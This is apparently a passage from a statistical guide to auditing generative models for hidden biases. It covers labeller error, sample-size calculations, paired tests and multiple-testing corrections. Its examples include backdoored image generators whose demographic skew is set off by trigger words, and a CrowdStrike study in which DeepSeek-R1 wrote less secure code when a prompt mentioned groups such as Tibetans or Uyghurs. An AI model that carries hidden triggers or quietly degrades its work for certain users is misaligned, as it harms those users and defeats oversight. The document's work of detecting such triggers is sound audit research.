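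*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the main sample and the human-checked one. It also suggests checking a few examples of each kind first, then checking more of the kind that contributes more uncertainty. With 30% women and the error rates above, the ideal human-checked sample would have nearly twice as many men as women. A random sample would have a little over twice as many, so it is close to ideal.

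### When the trigger changes the error

A more dangerous problem arises when the labeller makes different mistakes with different wordings. "Annual report" might lead to softer lighting, neater hair or business clothes, and the labeller might then mistake more men for women. If specificity falls from 97% to 94% with that phrase, the results change as follows:

| Phrase | True share of women | Observed, same error for both phrases | Observed, specificity of 94% with "annual report" |
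|---|---|---|---|
| "Training manual" | 30% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| "Annual report", no skew | 30% | 30.6% | 32.7% |
| "Annual report", real skew | 25% | 26.0% | 28.25% |

If there is no skew, the share of women still appears to rise by 2.1 percentage points. If the share really falls by 5 points, the auditor would see a fall of only 2.35. Generating more images would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

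The error can be much larger. Suppose a generator shows 30% women whether or not the prompt includes "unhappy". With the error rates that Doh and colleagues found for DeepFace, adding the word would lower the observed share from 23% to 3% or 4%, and the auditor would report a large skew that doesn't exist. A reference model removes this kind of error only if the phrase changes the lighting, clothes and faces in its images in the same way as in the suspect model's.

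Wei and colleagues checked for this risk in their study of emotion words by testing FairFace on 4,000 faces for each of six emotions. It recognised at least 97% of each gender for every emotion. Labelling error that small can't explain why their generators drew many more men for negative emotions such as anger, but it could matter for a small skew. If the classifier's sensitivity to women fell from 100% to 97%, the measured share of women in a generator's outputs would drop from 30% to just over 29%.

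#### Hiding the prompt and checking each arm

Labellers shouldn't know which prompt produced a picture. Someone who expects "annual report" prompts to produce fewer women may resolve doubtful cases to fit that expectation, and a vision-language model could be influenced too if it receives the prompt. The auditor should shuffle pictures from different prompts together, remove any identifying file names and cover the words "annual report" if they appear on a document in the scene. The people who check an automatic labeller shouldn't see its answers either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its form displayed the automatic verdict, which biases human answers towards it.

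The auditor should then measure sensitivity and specificity separately in each arm, meaning all the pictures from one model and one phrase. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why, using a language model that judged whether two others had answered biology questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for one model's answers but 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the better model look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends comparing this quantity between systems before applying the same correction to both. The lack of a significant difference doesn't justify a shared correction, because a small check could easily miss a real difference.

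Checking the labeller separately in each arm takes many hand-checked pictures when the skew is small. Two models (suspect and reference) and two phrases make four arms. Suppose people check 300 random pictures in each, and the labeller has 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Uncertainty about the error rates alone would then add a margin of about 4.6 points either way to the excess trigger effect, however many pictures the auditor generates. That is almost as large as the 5-point skew under investigation. If sensitivity and specificity were both 99.5%, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

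For a small skew, it may therefore be simpler to have people label every picture. At three seconds each, one person could label 5,000 pictures in a little over four hours. Two or three people should label them independently, without seeing the prompts, and how often they disagree in each arm would show whether "annual report" makes the figures harder to label.

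## Calculating how many outputs are needed

Hand labelling is practical for a few thousand pictures but not for hundreds of thousands, so the auditor should work out how many the audit needs before generating any. A guessed number may be too small to detect a skew. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which covers audits of the brands that language models recommend, simulated a test with five answers under each of two conditions. The test detected a large true effect only 15% to 23% of the time.

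### Comparing two shares

Suppose the auditor makes *n* pictures with each phrase, all independent of one another. If the true share of women is *p*, the measured share varies by chance around *p* with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variance of the difference between two independent shares is the sum of their variances, and the standard error is its square root:

> standard error = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

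A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short about half the time. To reach 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

> *n* per phrase = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

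The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.80. For a fall from 30% to 25%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.21 and 0.1875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The auditor therefore needs about 1,250 pictures with "annual report" and 1,250 with "training manual".

| Fall from 30% | Pictures per phrase, one model | Total, one model | Total with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32,600 | 65,300 | 262,000 |
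| 2 points | 8,080 | 16,200 | 65,300 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 2,500 | 10,300 |
| 10 points | 290 | 580 | 2,480 |

Halving the shift to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed, and raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more. Labelling errors also add to the total. With the 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity from the earlier example, it rises from 1,250 to about 1,500.

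The auditor should generate all the planned outputs before running any significance test. Someone who tests after each fifth of the outputs, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will get a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

### The cost of a reference model

The numbers in the last column of the table are about four times those in the column before it. The excess trigger effect combines four measured shares instead of two, so its variance is about twice as large for the same number of pictures per arm (one phrase in one model). The auditor therefore needs about twice as many pictures in each arm, and there are twice as many arms. For a 5-point excess, the auditor needs about 2,570 pictures per arm if the phrase has no effect in the reference model.

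*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) starts from the same fact, that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. It gets 16 by also assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The interaction can also be smaller than the main effect in an audit. If "annual report" also lowers the share of women by 2 points in the reference model, detecting the remaining 3-point excess would take about 7,060 pictures per arm, or 28,000 in total.

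The two arms need not have the same number of pictures. If the reference model is open and cheap to run, the auditor can make 10,000 pictures per phrase with it and then needs only about 1,440 per phrase from the suspect model, instead of 2,570. This helps when the suspect model is a paid service that limits requests.

An interaction between two words, such as "doctor" and "reading", is also a difference between differences, so it needs a similarly large sample even within one model. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) provides methods for audits that vary several signals at once.

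### McNemar's test for matched pairs

The calculation so far treats every output as independent. Résumé audits usually send matched pairs to the same employer, and the analysis can use this pairing. The audit by Gao and colleagues is a good example because they published the counts. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to each application.

| GPT-3.5-turbo's answers | Pairs |
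|---|---|
| The same for both applicants | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only to the White-sounding name | 953 |
| "Yes" only to the Black-sounding name | 443 |

The 22,628 pairs with the same answer add equally to both groups' totals, so they can't favour either group. Only the 1,396 discordant pairs, 5.8% of the total, carry information about the direction of the gap. McNemar's test checks whether they split evenly, as coin tosses would. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the statistic is:

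> (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The test statistic is about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

To plan such a test, the auditor needs an estimate of the share of pairs that will be discordant:

> pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × discordant share / gap²

If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, about 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 2.12 points with 80% power. If half the pairs were discordant, detecting the same gap would take about 8,700 pairs. Without pairing, it would take about 2,860 applications per group, based on GPT-3.5-turbo's overall "yes" rate of 91%. That is about 5,700 applications in total, compared with 2,000 for the paired design at 5.8% discordance.

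The audit gave every model the same number of pairs, but its estimates were more precise for some models because they produced fewer discordant pairs. Gemma-4-31B had 547 discordant pairs and an interval of about 0.2 points either side of the estimate. Claude 3 Haiku had 2,282 and an interval nearly twice as wide. As a result, Gemma's gap of 0.67 points was clearly different from zero, while Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 0.35 points was not.

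Both of these estimates favoured Black-sounding names, as did those for the other eleven later models, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names. The largest of these reversals was in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered "yes" only for the Black-sounding name in 2,183 pairs and only for the White-sounding name in 1,460. A one-sided test for discrimination against Black applicants would have missed all of these reversals, so an auditor who isn't sure of the direction should use a two-sided test, as the calculations here do.

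### The advice of Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that power falls as the share of pairs with differing outcomes rises, and that researchers rarely know this share in advance. Their audit sent pairs of job applicants to 300 employers, with one applicant in each pair reporting an arrest for a minor offence. Employers called back only the applicant with a clean record in 13% of cases and only the one with the arrest in 9%. If those are the true rates, a test with 300 pairs would detect the 4-point gap about three times in ten. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,080 pairs.

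A later chapter of Gaddis's book calculates how many pairs are needed to detect a 5-point gap with 90% power. The number rises from 603 when 15% of pairs are discordant to 1,035 when 25% are, and to 2,305 when 55% are. (The chapter gives the last figure for 55% agreement, but its formula produces that result for 55% disagreement.) It recommends filling in the expected table of outcomes before the study, with high and low guesses for each cell, and preferably running a small pilot to improve the guesses.

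They also offer a rule of thumb that matching helps when more than half of the pairs agree, though they note exceptions when the shares are far from 50%. The rule can mislead someone auditing a generator. If women appear in 30% of one set of pictures of engineers and 25% of another, two pictures chosen at random, one from each set, will agree on gender 60% of the time because most of the engineers in both sets are men. With the other 40% of pairs discordant, the formula gives about 1,250 pairs, which is the same number of pictures per set that two independent samples would need, so pairing them achieves nothing.

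Pairing helps only if the discordant share in the pilot is lower than the share that unrelated pictures would produce, which is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁).

### When pairing helps with a generator

Gao and colleagues had few discordant pairs partly because they turned off the models' randomness, so each request had one fixed answer. When an image generator makes two pictures from the same prompt, one may show a man and the other a woman. Matching can still reduce discordance by using the same scenes or the same randomness for both phrases.

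Using the same scenes matters because the share of women may vary between them. Suppose women appear in 50% of pictures of an engineer teaching a class and 10% of those of an engineer on an oil rig. If the auditor uses both scenes equally, the overall share is 30%. If the phrase has no effect, two pictures from randomly chosen scenes will differ in gender 42% of the time, but two from the same scene will differ only 34% of the time. The auditor therefore needs about a fifth fewer pictures when using the same scenes, because the difference between classrooms and oil rigs no longer adds noise to the comparison.

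Sharing the randomness can save more. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, illustrate the idea with two identical copies of a text model. If each copy makes its own random choices, the copies will sometimes give different answers, and it may take many answers to show that they are equally accurate. If both use the same random numbers, they always agree. More generally:

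> variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

Here the covariance measures how much the two outputs tend to succeed or fail together when they share random numbers. With separate draws from one prompt, the covariance is zero, so pairing the outputs does not reduce the variance of their difference. On three benchmarks, sharing the draws reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The average for each model stayed the same, because sharing changes only which outputs are paired.

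When testing an image generator, the auditor can use the same seed for both phrases, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) did for prompts that differed only in the gender they specified. If this reduced the discordant share from 40% to 20%, the auditor would need about 630 pairs instead of 1,250 to detect the "annual report" skew. In the extreme case, the phrase would change some women to men and never the reverse, so only 5% of pairs would be discordant and about 160 pairs would be enough.

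Sharing random numbers is less reliable when two text prompts differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calculated how often the same random number would select the same next token (a word or part of a word) for two prompts whose probabilities differed by a total of 18 percentage points. The best possible method would do so 82% of the time. A simple method that arranges the tokens in a fixed order did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the vocabulary and how concentrated the probabilities were. An auditor who doesn't know how a service uses its seed should therefore measure the benefit in a pilot before reducing the sample.

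#### Why not switch the randomness off?

Removing a text model's randomness can hide the skew. Suppose a model writing about an engineer chooses "she" 30% of the time, or 25% when the prompt mentions an annual report. Without randomness, it will choose "he" for both prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the randomness to reduce noise, because this can change the average and increase the differences between prompts.

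If the service provides next-token probabilities, Miller recommends using them directly. A single request would then give a probability, such as 30% or 25%, that would otherwise have to be estimated from hundreds of outputs. This works only when one token determines the outcome, as with a "yes" or "no" or a pronoun at a known position.

### Several pictures from the same prompt

Auditors often make several pictures from each prompt, since writing good prompts takes longer than generating pictures. Pictures from the same prompt aren't independent. If the first three pictures of an engineer on an oil rig show men, the fourth probably will too, so it adds less information than a picture of a new scene would.

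The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outputs from one prompt are. It is 0 if every prompt has the same share of women and 1 if each prompt always gives the same gender. In the example with classrooms and oil rigs, it is about 0.19. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the sample:

> design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of outputs per prompt. With 20 pictures per prompt and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. An auditor who uses different prompts for each phrase then needs 6,000 pictures per phrase to get as much information as 1,250 independent ones would provide.

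In practice, even a weak correlation between outputs from the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many outputs per prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171 and the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. The audit treated them as independent, which made its margins of error about 2.3 times too narrow. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, the correlation was only 0.066, but each of the 63 items contributed about 133 observations, so the 8,387 observations carried as much information as about 870 independent ones.

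Reports should state the number of prompts as well as the number of outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted 4 prompts as failures. The developer didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses failed, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a failed response.

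### More prompts or more pictures per prompt?

If both phrases appear in every scene, much of the variation between scenes cancels out, and the design effect above is too pessimistic. What remains is variation in the phrase's effect, which might be 15 points in one scene and zero in another. Miller's formula for the number of prompts separates this from the randomness of individual outputs:

> prompts needed = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/*m* + σ₂²/*m*) / difference²

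Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances among outputs from the same prompt under each phrase, averaged over prompts. Generating more outputs per prompt reduces the σ terms but leaves ω² unchanged.

The table applies this to a fall from 30% to 25%, with ρ set to 0.2 and the standard deviation of the phrase's effect between scenes set to 10 percentage points.

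| Pictures per prompt | Different prompts for each phrase: pictures per phrase | Same scenes for both phrases: pictures per phrase | Number of shared scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 1,160 | 232 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 1,640 | 82 |
| 50 | 13,500 | 2,600 | 52 |

An audit always needs the fewest pictures when it generates one per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves a similar result for its own measure of how models differ, provided that new prompts take no effort to produce. In practice, someone has to write each prompt and check that it doesn't hint at a gender. Using five pictures per prompt increases the number of pictures by about an eighth but cuts the number of prompts by more than three quarters, which is usually worthwhile. It also lets the auditor estimate ρ, which is impossible with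 one picture per prompt.

Generating more pictures can't make up for having too few scenes. Under the assumptions in the table, 31 scenes would not give 80% power even with a million pictures of each, because the average effect in those 31 might differ too much from the average over all scenes. Reaching 80% power with 50 scenes would take about 54 pictures of each phrase in every scene.

This limit applies when the auditor wants to generalise to other scenes. If the auditor only cares about the 31 scenes in the test, ω² drops out of the formula and more pictures always help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model's varying answers. When Wang compared models question by question, answers usually contributed more noise than questions across many benchmarks. On a programming test with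 164 questions, two typical models had to score 11 points apart to differ significantly. Either pairing by question or averaging many answers per question lowered this to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Rewording existing scenes is a compromise when new ones are hard to find. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of requests among questions, wordings and repeats on a general-knowledge test. Choosing the best division for each total roughly halved the error. Repeating every question three times in one wording gave margins of error that were too narrow when the total was small, because they ignored the effect of the wording.

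### Testing in the wrong contexts

All these numbers assume that the trigger works in the scenes under test. If it works in only a few of them, even a strong skew can be almost undetectable.

Suppose a phrase raises the share of women from 30% to 80%, but only in pictures of hospitals. An auditor who tests hospital scenes needs about a dozen pictures per phrase, or a few more with an exact test, which suits small samples better. If only 2% of the auditor's prompts are about hospitals, the average share rises from 30% to just 31%, and detecting that takes about 33,300 pictures per phrase. If the trigger works in a fraction *f* of prompts, the average effect is multiplied by *f* and the required sample by roughly 1/*f*², which here is a factor of 2,500.

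A small set of scenes may also miss those where the skew appears. If the skew appears in 2% of possible scenes, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Sampling about 150 scenes brings that chance below 5%.

Companies that run online experiments have the same problem. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including users who never encounter a change dilutes its measured effect, so analysts often compare only those who do. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every case in which the change makes a difference can take substantial resources. An auditor who doesn't know which context triggers the skew can't restrict the comparison this way, but can report results separately for each kind of scene.

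Testing each context separately can take far fewer pictures than testing one average across all of them. Suppose the auditor sorts the scenes into 50 contexts of equal size, one of which is hospitals. About 35 pictures of each phrase per context, or 1,750 per phrase in total, would reveal the 50-point shift in hospitals, even with the stricter threshold that 50 tests require. The single average would take 33,300 per phrase. The separate tests would miss a 5-point shift that occurred in every context, but the auditor could still look for one by averaging over all 50.

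### Checking the plan before the main run

Formulas give a useful first estimate, and a simulation can then account for details they leave out, such as refused requests, uneven numbers of pictures and labelling errors that vary between groups. The auditor first runs a pilot, perhaps 40 scenes with five pictures per arm, to estimate the share of women, how much it varies between scenes and how often requests fail. A program then simulates thousands of complete audits with these properties and a 5-point skew, and analyses each one exactly as the auditor plans to analyse the real data. The proportion of these audits that detect the skew is an estimate of the power. With 1,000 simulated audits, this estimate is usually within about 2.5 points of the true power when that is near 80%.

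The simulation should also include audits with no skew. If more than about 5% of them give a significant result, the planned analysis is faulty, most likely because it treats pictures from the same scene as independent. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate power by formula or simulation and, when comparing two models, can account for items that are difficult for both.

The pilot's estimates are uncertain, so the auditor should try a range of values. If 40 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the true share could easily be between 30% and 50%. The number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point shift then ranges from about 940 to 1,570, and planning for the higher figure is safer.

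For "annual report", a reasonable plan would use 237 scenes and have each model generate ten pictures per scene for each phrase, or 9,480 pictures in total. This gives 80% power to detect a 5-point excess if ρ is 0.2 and the excess varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points. At three seconds per picture, one person could label them all in about eight hours.

Real outputs can reveal problems that a simulation doesn't include. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compared two samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, and then measured models that had received known proportions of harmful training data. Its main tests used 30 questions, each worded six ways, and the analysis treated the questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from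 the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

An image auditor can do much the same with pilot pictures from the control prompt. Comparing two sets of these pictures serves as the test with no true difference, and replacing a sixth of the women in one set with men plants a 5-point skew, as described earlier. Even a sound audit with 80% power will miss one in five such skews, so the auditor should draw many samples of whole scenes from the pilot, each as large as the planned audit, and plant a new skew in each. If the analysis detects far fewer than 80% of the planted skews, the auditor should find the fault or enlarge the sample before starting the main run.

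## Searching when the trigger is unknown

The plan for "annual report" needs only 9,480 pictures because the auditor already suspects that phrase. An auditor who suspects only that some phrase lowers the share of women has to test many phrases, and each test adds another chance of a false positive.

### The cost of testing everything

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole search at or below 5%. The table shows how the correction increases the sample size needed for 80% power to detect a fall from 30% to 25%.

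| Search | Comparisons | Threshold for each | Trigger pictures for each | Trigger pictures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned phrase | 1 | 5% | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 phrases | 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,810 | 3.8 million |
| All pairs of the 1,000 phrases | 499,500 | 0.00001% | 6,050 | 3 billion |

Going from one comparison to half a million requires many more pictures, mostly because there are more candidates to test. The stricter threshold multiplies the pictures needed for each comparison by less than five.

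The auditor needs fewer control pictures if all the phrases share one control wording. With 100,000 control pictures, the control share has almost no chance error, and each of the 1,000 phrases then needs only about 1,840 pictures. The phrases still need about 1.8 million pictures in total, and labelling those by hand at three seconds each would take about 1,500 hours.

The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. An auditor who will recheck every finding can tolerate a few, and can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed this in 1995. Their procedure uses each phrase's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. To hold the false discovery rate at 10% over 1,000 phrases, the auditor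 sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.01%, the second with 0.02%, the third with 0.03% and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and counts that phrase and all those before it as findings.

False-discovery-rate control saves more pictures when there are more triggers. If 20 of the 1,000 phrases lower the share of women by 5 points, perhaps because a whole topic sets off the skew, each phrase needs about 2,500 pictures instead of 3,810. The method saves few pictures in a search for a single implanted phrase, because that phrase's p-value has to meet the first limit, which is nearly as strict as Bonferroni's.

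### A search for triggers in DeepSeek-R1

The American security company CrowdStrike ran this kind of search on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) uses the design of a trigger audit, but it measures the quality of the model's computer code rather than how the model depicts or judges people.

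CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and put a short description of the customer in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request. The model might be writing code "for a financial institution", for example, or for one "based in Taiwan". These details were irrelevant to the task. The model answered each task five times under each of 121 configurations, producing 30,250 answers. A second language model scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

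With no added description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

#### Is the rise larger than chance?

Each configuration produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). A simple comparison of 27.2% with 19% gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be significant for a single planned test, but there were 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, and the Bonferroni threshold for 120 tests is about 0.0004. If no description had an effect, three or four of the 120 comparisons would still give a p-value of 0.03 or less, and the highest rate among the 121 configurations would typically be about 25%.

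The finding could still be true. If Tibet really raised the rate by 8.2 points, a test with 250 answers per configuration and the corrected threshold would detect the rise only about 9% of the time. CrowdStrike calls several of the deviations statistically significant but gives no p-values and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of tests.

The same 50 tasks appeared in every configuration, so a paired test, which compares the two rates task by task, would be more precise than this simple test. If differences between tasks accounted for half of the variation in the results, and Tibet had the same effect on every task, the p-value would fall to about 0.002. Task differences would have to account for more than 60% of the variation to bring the p-value below the corrected threshold. Pairing would help less if Tibet affected only a few tasks.

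#### What related triggers add

Agreement among configurations could be much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike lists 12 general settings, such as a healthcare provider, nine geopolitical ones, such as "run by Uyghurs", and 13 named organisations. The first two lists each count "none" as an option. CrowdStrike probably combined every general setting with every geopolitical one and used the organisations on their own, since that gives exactly 121 configurations.

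If so, Tibet appeared in 12 configurations with 3,000 answers in total, and the same 12 settings without any geopolitical detail produced another 3,000. Comparing these two sets would detect an average rise of about 3.7 points with 80% power, even after correcting for eight geopolitical descriptions. This treats the answers as independent, which is only roughly right. An auditor could also check the direction of each of the 12 comparisons. If Tibet had no effect, the chance of the rate rising in all 12 settings would be one in 4,096.

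This comparison would also fix a problem with the published one. The 27.2% rate is for prompts that mention an industrial control system in Tibet, while the 19% rate is for prompts that mention no customer. Some of the rise could come from the industrial control system rather than from Tibet. CrowdStrike gives no rate for the matched control, which is the same system without Tibet. It also doesn't give the Western models' rates with the triggers, so readers can't calculate an excess trigger effect.

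CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but the auditor has to define the group of related triggers before seeing the results. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for Islamic State also had nearly twice as many flaws. An auditor who chose a hypothesis after seeing these results could fit them to either "topics sensitive to the Chinese government" or "groups that many people condemn", which are different hypotheses.

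DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, so the remaining answers may cover an easier or harder mix of tasks. A person checked the scoring model on only 85 answers, fewer than one per configuration. The scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, but the sample is too small to show whether the model scored code that mentioned Tibet more harshly.

#### A replication that found nothing

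*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to reproduce the result with two of the main triggers and a control. The attempt closest to the original used 20 tasks with five answers each and found no noticeable difference. A test on 282 coding problems from an existing benchmark, which used a rule-based program instead of a language model to check the code, also found no noticeable difference.

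These attempts are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per trigger, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would be significant only about 28% of the time. About 85% of the answers also counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, so either the tasks were much harder for the model or the scoring was harsher. An effect with the same odds ratio would raise 85% only to about 90%, which 100 answers would detect about one time in five. The 282 problems are a better test and would detect the effect about 64% of the time if the baseline there was near 19%. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details that a replication might need.

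The two teams may not have tested the same thing. In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group", whereas CrowdStrike saw refusals in nearly half of its Falun Gong requests. Results can depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 diverged from the other models in all ten categories, but a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. CrowdStrike ran the full open model directly, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Anyone repeating the study should say which copy they use.

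### Screening first, then confirming

An auditor can reduce the work of a search by splitting it into two stages. The first quickly tests every candidate trigger against a lenient threshold. The second retests only the candidates that meet it, using new images and a strict threshold.

Suppose the auditor makes 1,360 pictures with each of 1,000 phrases and keeps every phrase whose p-value is below 10%. A phrase that lowers the share of women from 30% to 25% will survive 90% of the time. About 100 harmless phrases will also survive. The auditor then makes 3,600 new pictures with each survivor and applies a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. The search takes about 1.7 million trigger pictures instead of 3.8 million and has about the same power.

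The savings are modest because even a lenient test needs many pictures to detect a 5-point shift. The same two stages would need only about 80,000 pictures to detect a rise from 30% to 55%, about the size of the smallest demographic excess in the backdoors of Naseh and colleagues.

The second stage must use new pictures because the screen tends to select phrases whose results were extreme by chance. If all 1,000 phrases were harmless, the one with the largest apparent fall would still seem to lower the share of women by nearly 6 points. An auditor who reported that figure would be reporting a skew of the expected size in a generator that had none. In a fresh sample, the phrase's apparent effect would usually be close to zero. Because the pictures are new, the second stage can also correct for 100 tests instead of 1,000.

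A real generator will give more survivors than this, since ordinary words also change who appears. If harmless phrases commonly shift the share of women by several points, a 5-point trigger won't stand out when only the suspect model is tested. When the reference model takes little compute to run, screening with both models and ranking the phrases by excess trigger effect works better. Otherwise, the auditor can wait until the second stage to run the reference model, but will then have many survivors to test. The second stage should also use new scenes, so that a quirk of the first set can't produce the same result twice.

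CrowdStrike's 121 configurations could serve as a first stage. CrowdStrike ran a follow-up in which DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs from a longer prompt. The site had severe flaws every time, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A website for football fans had milder flaws. But the follow-up used a different task and combined several triggers, so it can't confirm the figure for Tibet.

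To confirm the result, researchers could request code for an industrial control system on new tasks, with and without Tibet in the prompt. If the true rise is 8.2 points, about 410 answers with each wording would give 80% power. The true rise is probably smaller, because CrowdStrike singled out this configuration from so many. Detecting a 5-point rise with the same power would take about 1,060 answers with each wording, still far fewer than the original 30,250.

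### From single words to pairs

The same approach can find some composite triggers. If each word in a pair has a small effect alone, as "doctor" and "reading" did, the auditor can screen single words and then combine the ones that show an effect.

With leakage like theirs, a screen using about 76 pictures per word from each model would keep a trigger word 90% of the time. Starting from 1,000 words, the auditor would keep both words of the pair about 81% of the time, along with about 100 harmless ones. A hundred words make 4,950 pairs, and 30 pictures per pair are enough to recognise a skew as large as the one from "doctor" and "reading". The search would take about 225,000 pictures from the suspect model, compared with about 15 million to test all 499,500 pairs for the same skew without screening.

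If only one of the two trigger words produces a detectable skew on its own, the auditor has to pair each word that passed the first screening with every word on the original list. That adds about 90,000 pairs and 2.7 million pictures.

The search is easier because words related to a trigger can also produce the skew. Naseh and colleagues replaced one trigger word at a time in prompts to the altered model and found that the skew largely persisted. Dark-skinned people appeared in 80.8% of pictures for the original pair, "doctor" and "reading", compared with 77.0% for "physician" and "reading", 79.0% for "doctor" and "studying", and 72.5% for "nurse" and "reading". An auditor could therefore sort a large vocabulary into groups of related words and begin by testing one word from each.

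Screening single words fails when a trigger's words show none of the skew on their own, as in the yellow-wall backdoor. It also fails when the full skew is small. "Doctor" and "reading" alone each produced about 30% of the pair's excess effect. At that rate, if a pair lowered the share of women by 5 points, each word alone would lower it by about 1.5 points. Screening 1,000 words for an effect that small would take about 16 million pictures.

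Another option is to put many candidate words into each prompt. A prompt with ten of them contains 45 pairs, so about 11,100 well-chosen prompts could cover all 499,500 pairs. This could reveal a very strong skew, but not a shift of a few percentage points. The other eight words also affect who appears, and they may weaken the trigger.

### Treating the phrases as an ensemble

All these methods judge each phrase separately. Employers present the same difficulty as phrases, because a résumé study sends each one only a few applications. Kline and Walters instead treat the study as an ensemble of many small experiments, one for each employer. No single experiment can show much about its employer, but together they show how much employers differ, which helps in judging each one.

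As described earlier, an employer that ignores race and calls back two of four applicants will pick the two White ones one time in six, so that pattern alone is weak evidence. But in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 34% of the employers that made two calls called only the White applicants, about twice as many as chance would produce. From the pattern of callbacks, Kline and Walters calculate that at most 56% of the employers making two calls ignored race. Bayes' rule, which combines such background information with the evidence on a particular case, then gives the highest possible probability that one of these employers is innocent:

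> (1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

At least 73% of the employers that called only the two White applicants were discriminating. In a newer study of applications from college graduates, the figure was at least 85%.

The background information matters because a fixed significance level is misleading when almost none of the units are triggers. Suppose two phrases in 1,000 are triggers and the auditor flags every phrase with a p-value below 1%. About ten harmless phrases will be flagged. Even if both triggers are flagged too, about 83% of the findings will be false.

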